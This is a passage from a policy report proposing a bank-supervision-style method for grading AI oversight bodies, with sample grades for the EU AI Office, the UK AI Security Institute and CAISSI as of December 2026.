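Trust and safety, the dimension closest to frontier oversight, accounts for a fifth of the score before that deduction. The index also relies on publicly verifiable evidence wherever possible, so an unpublished model test would be hard to count. It is a reasonable source on how widely a country has adopted responsible AI policies, but a high rank is weak evidence that the country's testers can examine a new model from OpenAI.

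Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, another well-known ranking, is less relevant because it measures how well governments can use AI for the public's benefit. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists it under AI development and adoption instead of governance.

### How the IMF and World Bank assess bank supervisors

Banking has the most developed method for judging supervisors' work as well as their powers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against the 29 principles in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). Assessors must decide whether a country meets each principle "in practice and not just in theory". They trace supervision from the law through guidance, inspections and reports to evidence of enforcement, and check whether supervisors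 have the autonomy, skills, resources and commitment to do the work.

The committee recommends two outside assessors with experience of supervision. They interview officials, bankers and auditors, and may read internal guidelines and, where the law allows, confidential assessments of individual banks. If officials withhold information, the assessors note this and how it could affect the accuracy of their assessment.

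The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant. The scale deliberately has no middle grade, so assessors can't avoid a clear statement. A country that has all the formal rules can still be materially non-compliant if supervision has clearly not worked. Assessors can also mark a principle "not applicable", though the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warns them about activities that are small now and may grow.

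The committee puts more weight on the written commentary than on the grades. It does not aim to rank countries, and it warns that counting their "compliant" grades is unlikely to be informative, partly because a country with large, complex banks has to meet a higher standard. The same should apply in AI, since a body that supervises the companies with the most capable models needs more skill than one whose developers are a year behind.

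*Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 of these assessments from 2012 to mid-2023. Countries did worst on the principle that covers independence, accountability, resources and legal protection for supervisors. About a third had significant weaknesses in how they made banks correct problems, and assessors found delayed action in a fifth. Countries with better grades for powers, independence and resources tended to have less fragile banks. This is a correlation, and good government in general may produce both good supervisors and safe banks. All the researchers worked at the IMF, which carries out the assessments.

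The bank failures of March 2023 show that the commentary can warn of problems the grades miss. In the last full assessment of the United States, in 2015, assessors graded it largely compliant on supervisors' responsibilities and powers. An IMF review in 2020 gave more warning, reporting that on-site examinations had become much less frequent and that many banks were too slow to address supervisors' concerns. It recommended clearer rules for escalation. Silicon Valley Bank failed three years later with many supervisory findings still unresolved. In Switzerland, the grade itself was a warning, since assessors had found the country materially non-compliant on independence and resources in 2014.

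These examples were chosen with hindsight. Assessment reports contain many warnings, and a fair test would also count the warnings about countries where no bank failed. The warnings also didn't prevent the failures. But the method is a better model for AI oversight than the national indices, because the assessors meet the supervisors and ask for evidence of what they did. AI has no equivalent of the 29 agreed principles yet, and few people have supervised frontier developers.

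A full assessment takes a lot of work. The IMF sometimes reviews only a few parts of the system and gives no grades. Someone assessing AI oversight with little time could do the same, for example by examining only detection and follow-through.

### When an indicator becomes a target

People who know which figures they will be judged by tend to improve those figures, whether or not they improve the work. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

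In one documented case, environmental auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just under the legal limit. The limit had become a target, so the readings were no longer a good guide to pollution.

Suppose a government judges a testing centre by the number of tests it completes. With 600 staff-weeks a year, the centre can run 30 tests that take 20 staff-weeks each or 120 tests that take 5. If a long test has a 40 per cent chance of finding a serious fault and a short one has a 5 per cent chance, the centre would find on average 12 serious faults a year with long tests and 6 with short ones. If the centre switched from long tests to short ones, the government would see four times as many tests and might not notice that the centre was finding half as many faults.

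One remedy is to judge supervisors by outcomes instead of activity, as a paper on bank supervision summarised by Starling Insights recommends. In AI this only moves the problem, since outcomes are hard to attribute and a centre can improve its repair rate by reporting only faults that are easy to fix. Three other precautions help:

- **Rotate some indicators.** The assessor publishes a pool of ten and chooses three by lot after the year has ended, so staff can't concentrate on those three in advance. A few others stay the same every year to allow comparison over time.
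- **Use outside assessors.** Two people who don't depend on the body or the developers for work should grade it separately. Their first grades stay on file, since large disagreements show where the evidence is thin.
- **Open the records to audit.** The assessor picks ten findings at random and follows each from the first test to the repair. This makes it harder to inflate the numbers, though staff can still leave a finding out of the records altogether.

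The reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful support the use of outside assessors and audits, but they did not test rotating indicators.

### A one-page assessment form

The form gives each link one grade for capacity and another for performance, with the performance grade left blank if the body has had no occasion to act. "Strong" means the link works, or could work, for most leading developers and most stages of their work. "Partial" means it works for only some of them or faces a significant obstacle, and "weak" means it mostly doesn't work. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't support any of these grades.

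Confidence is the assessor's estimate of the chance that a full review with access to confidential records would leave the grade unchanged. High means about 90 per cent, medium about 70 and low about 50. The date is that of the latest important evidence, which may be much older than the assessment.

| Link | Question | Indicator | Evidence required | Capacity: grade, confidence | Performance: grade, confidence | Date |
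|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Whom can the body deal with, and at what stage? | Share of leading developers covered at each stage | Legal articles, signed agreements, record of use | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Access and technical ability | What can staff see, and can they judge it? | Share of major releases tested before launch; days and depth of access | Test logs, system cards, technical staff numbers | ____ | ____ | ____ |
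| Detection | How soon does the body hear of incidents? | Median detection lag; share of press-reported incidents it knew about before publication | Dated incident register | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Independence | Can it act against the wishes of industry or government? | Decisions that a developer or minister opposed | Terms of appointment, draft and final reports | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Follow-through | Do findings lead to repairs? | Share of findings repaired and rechecked | List of all findings, retest results | ____ | ____ | ____ |

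A voluntary body depends on developers' consent, and the assessor records this only under legal coverage to avoid penalising the body twice. The capacity grade for access then covers the staff, tools and rights the body has when a company cooperates.

### The three bodies in December 2026

These grades rest on the public evidence from the earlier sections. Another assessor could reasonably move several of them by one step.

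**EU AI Office**

| Link | Capacity | Performance | Main evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Strong (high) | Partial (high) | Binding powers over the leading developers, with internal use disputed; formal requests but no known evaluations or fines | Nov 2026 |
| Access and technical ability | Partial (high) | Unknown | Broad rights of access, but about 38 people in the AI safety unit | Sept 2026 |
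| Detection | Partial (medium) | Partial (medium) | A reporting duty with disputed scope; early notice of some incidents, others learned from the press | Nov 2026 |
| Independence | Partial (medium) | Unknown | Protection from national governments, but not from other commissioners | Dec 2026 |
| Follow-through | Partial (high) | Unknown | Power to fine, but specific safeguards require an evaluation or the company's agreement; replies received, no known repairs | Nov 2026 |

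**UK AI Security Institute**

| Link | Capacity | Performance | Main evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Weak (high) | Partial (medium) | No statutory powers; leading companies usually cooperated | Oct 2026 |
| Access and technical ability | Strong (high) | Partial (medium) | About 90 technical staff in 2025 and its own cyber ranges; one to three of four major releases tested | Oct 2026 |
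| Detection | Weak (medium) | Unknown | No power to demand incident reports | Aug 2026 |
| Independence | Weak (medium) | Partial (low) | Part of a ministry; public scientific disagreement with Anthropic | 2026 |
| Follow-through | Weak (high) | Partial (medium) | No power to order repairs; several documented by the companies, some after repeated tests | Aug 2026 |

**CAISSI**

| Link | Capacity | Performance | Main evidence | Date |
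|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Weak (high) | Partial (high) | Voluntary agreements with five companies | May 2026 |
| Access and technical ability | Partial (medium) | Unknown | Regular budget of $10 million; number of models tested in 2026 not public | Nov 2026 |
| Detection | Weak (medium) | Unknown | No power to demand incident reports; state laws send them elsewhere | May 2026 |
| Independence | Weak (medium) | Weak (medium) | No permanent director; public reports stopped; probable White House influence | Nov 2026 |
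| Follow-through | Weak (high) | Partial (low) | No power to order repairs; several documented in 2025, none known in 2026 | Sept 2025 |

The tables contain 24 grades other than "unknown", 10 with high confidence, 12 with medium and 2 with low. If those confidence levels are right, a full review would change about five or six of them:

(10 × 0.1) + (12 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.5) = 5.6

CAISSI's follow-through grade is based on repairs from 2025. The centre's leadership has changed several times since, so it may no longer work the same way.

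### The order depends on the question

If weak, partial and strong are scored as 1, 2 and 3, the EU AI Office ranks first on capacity under all three rules. The bodies can't be ranked on performance, because the order depends on the unknown grades. The EU office would average 1.4 if all its unknown grades were weak and 2.6 if they were all strong. The range is 1.8 to 2.2 for the UK institute and 1.4 to 2.2 for CAISSI. Leaving out the unknown grades would give the EU office and the UK institute the same average of 2.0, but it would hide how little outsiders know about the EU office's work.

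The ranking is clearer for a more specific question, such as what each body could do if a developer refused to cooperate in January 2027. The EU office could demand the developer's documents and fine it for withholding them, while the British and American bodies could only ask for them. The EU office would therefore rank first, with the other two tied.

On the public evidence, the UK institute ranks first at finding a dangerous ability in an American model before its release in 2026. CAISI probably ranks second because it has agreements for such tests, though it may have tested more models than the UK institute. The EU office ranks last because it has no known evaluations.

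Ranking the bodies by documented repairs also puts the UK institute first, CAISI second and the EU office third, partly because the EU office gained its enforcement powers only recently.

The EU office ranks first for learning about incidents at developers, despite its mixed record, because companies must legally report serious incidents to it. There isn't enough evidence to rank the other two.

### Unpublished facts that could change a grade

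Secret evidence could change CAISSI's grades more than any other body's. The centre may have tested every major American model in 2026 and sent the results to the White House. If so, its access grade would rise to strong, and its follow-through grade would also rise if a developer changed a release because of the results. It may equally have stopped publishing because it was testing very little. The reason it stopped also matters for its independence grade, because an order to protect a company would suggest less independence than a decision to keep attack methods secret.

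If the EU office has confidentially evaluated a model since August, that would settle its grade for access, which is currently unknown. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic could show that the office prompted repairs. The office's grade for independence would fall to weak if officials recommended a penalty and commissioners blocked it for trade reasons.

The UK institute's test logs would show whether it had Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 before their release. If it had neither, it tested only one of the four releases in the count, and its grade for access would fall to weak. A full list of the institute's findings could lower its grade for follow-through, because the companies chose which repairs to describe.

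The assessor can note beside a grade which fact would change it, then ask someone with access to check that fact. For example, a parliamentary committee or a government auditor could answer "How many major models did the centre test for at least ten days before release?" with a single number that reveals little about the models. The Basel committee has found that assessors and supervisors can often settle secrecy problems by special arrangement. If the body still refuses, the assessor should record the refusal and keep the grade at "unknown", because officials may be legally required to stay silent.
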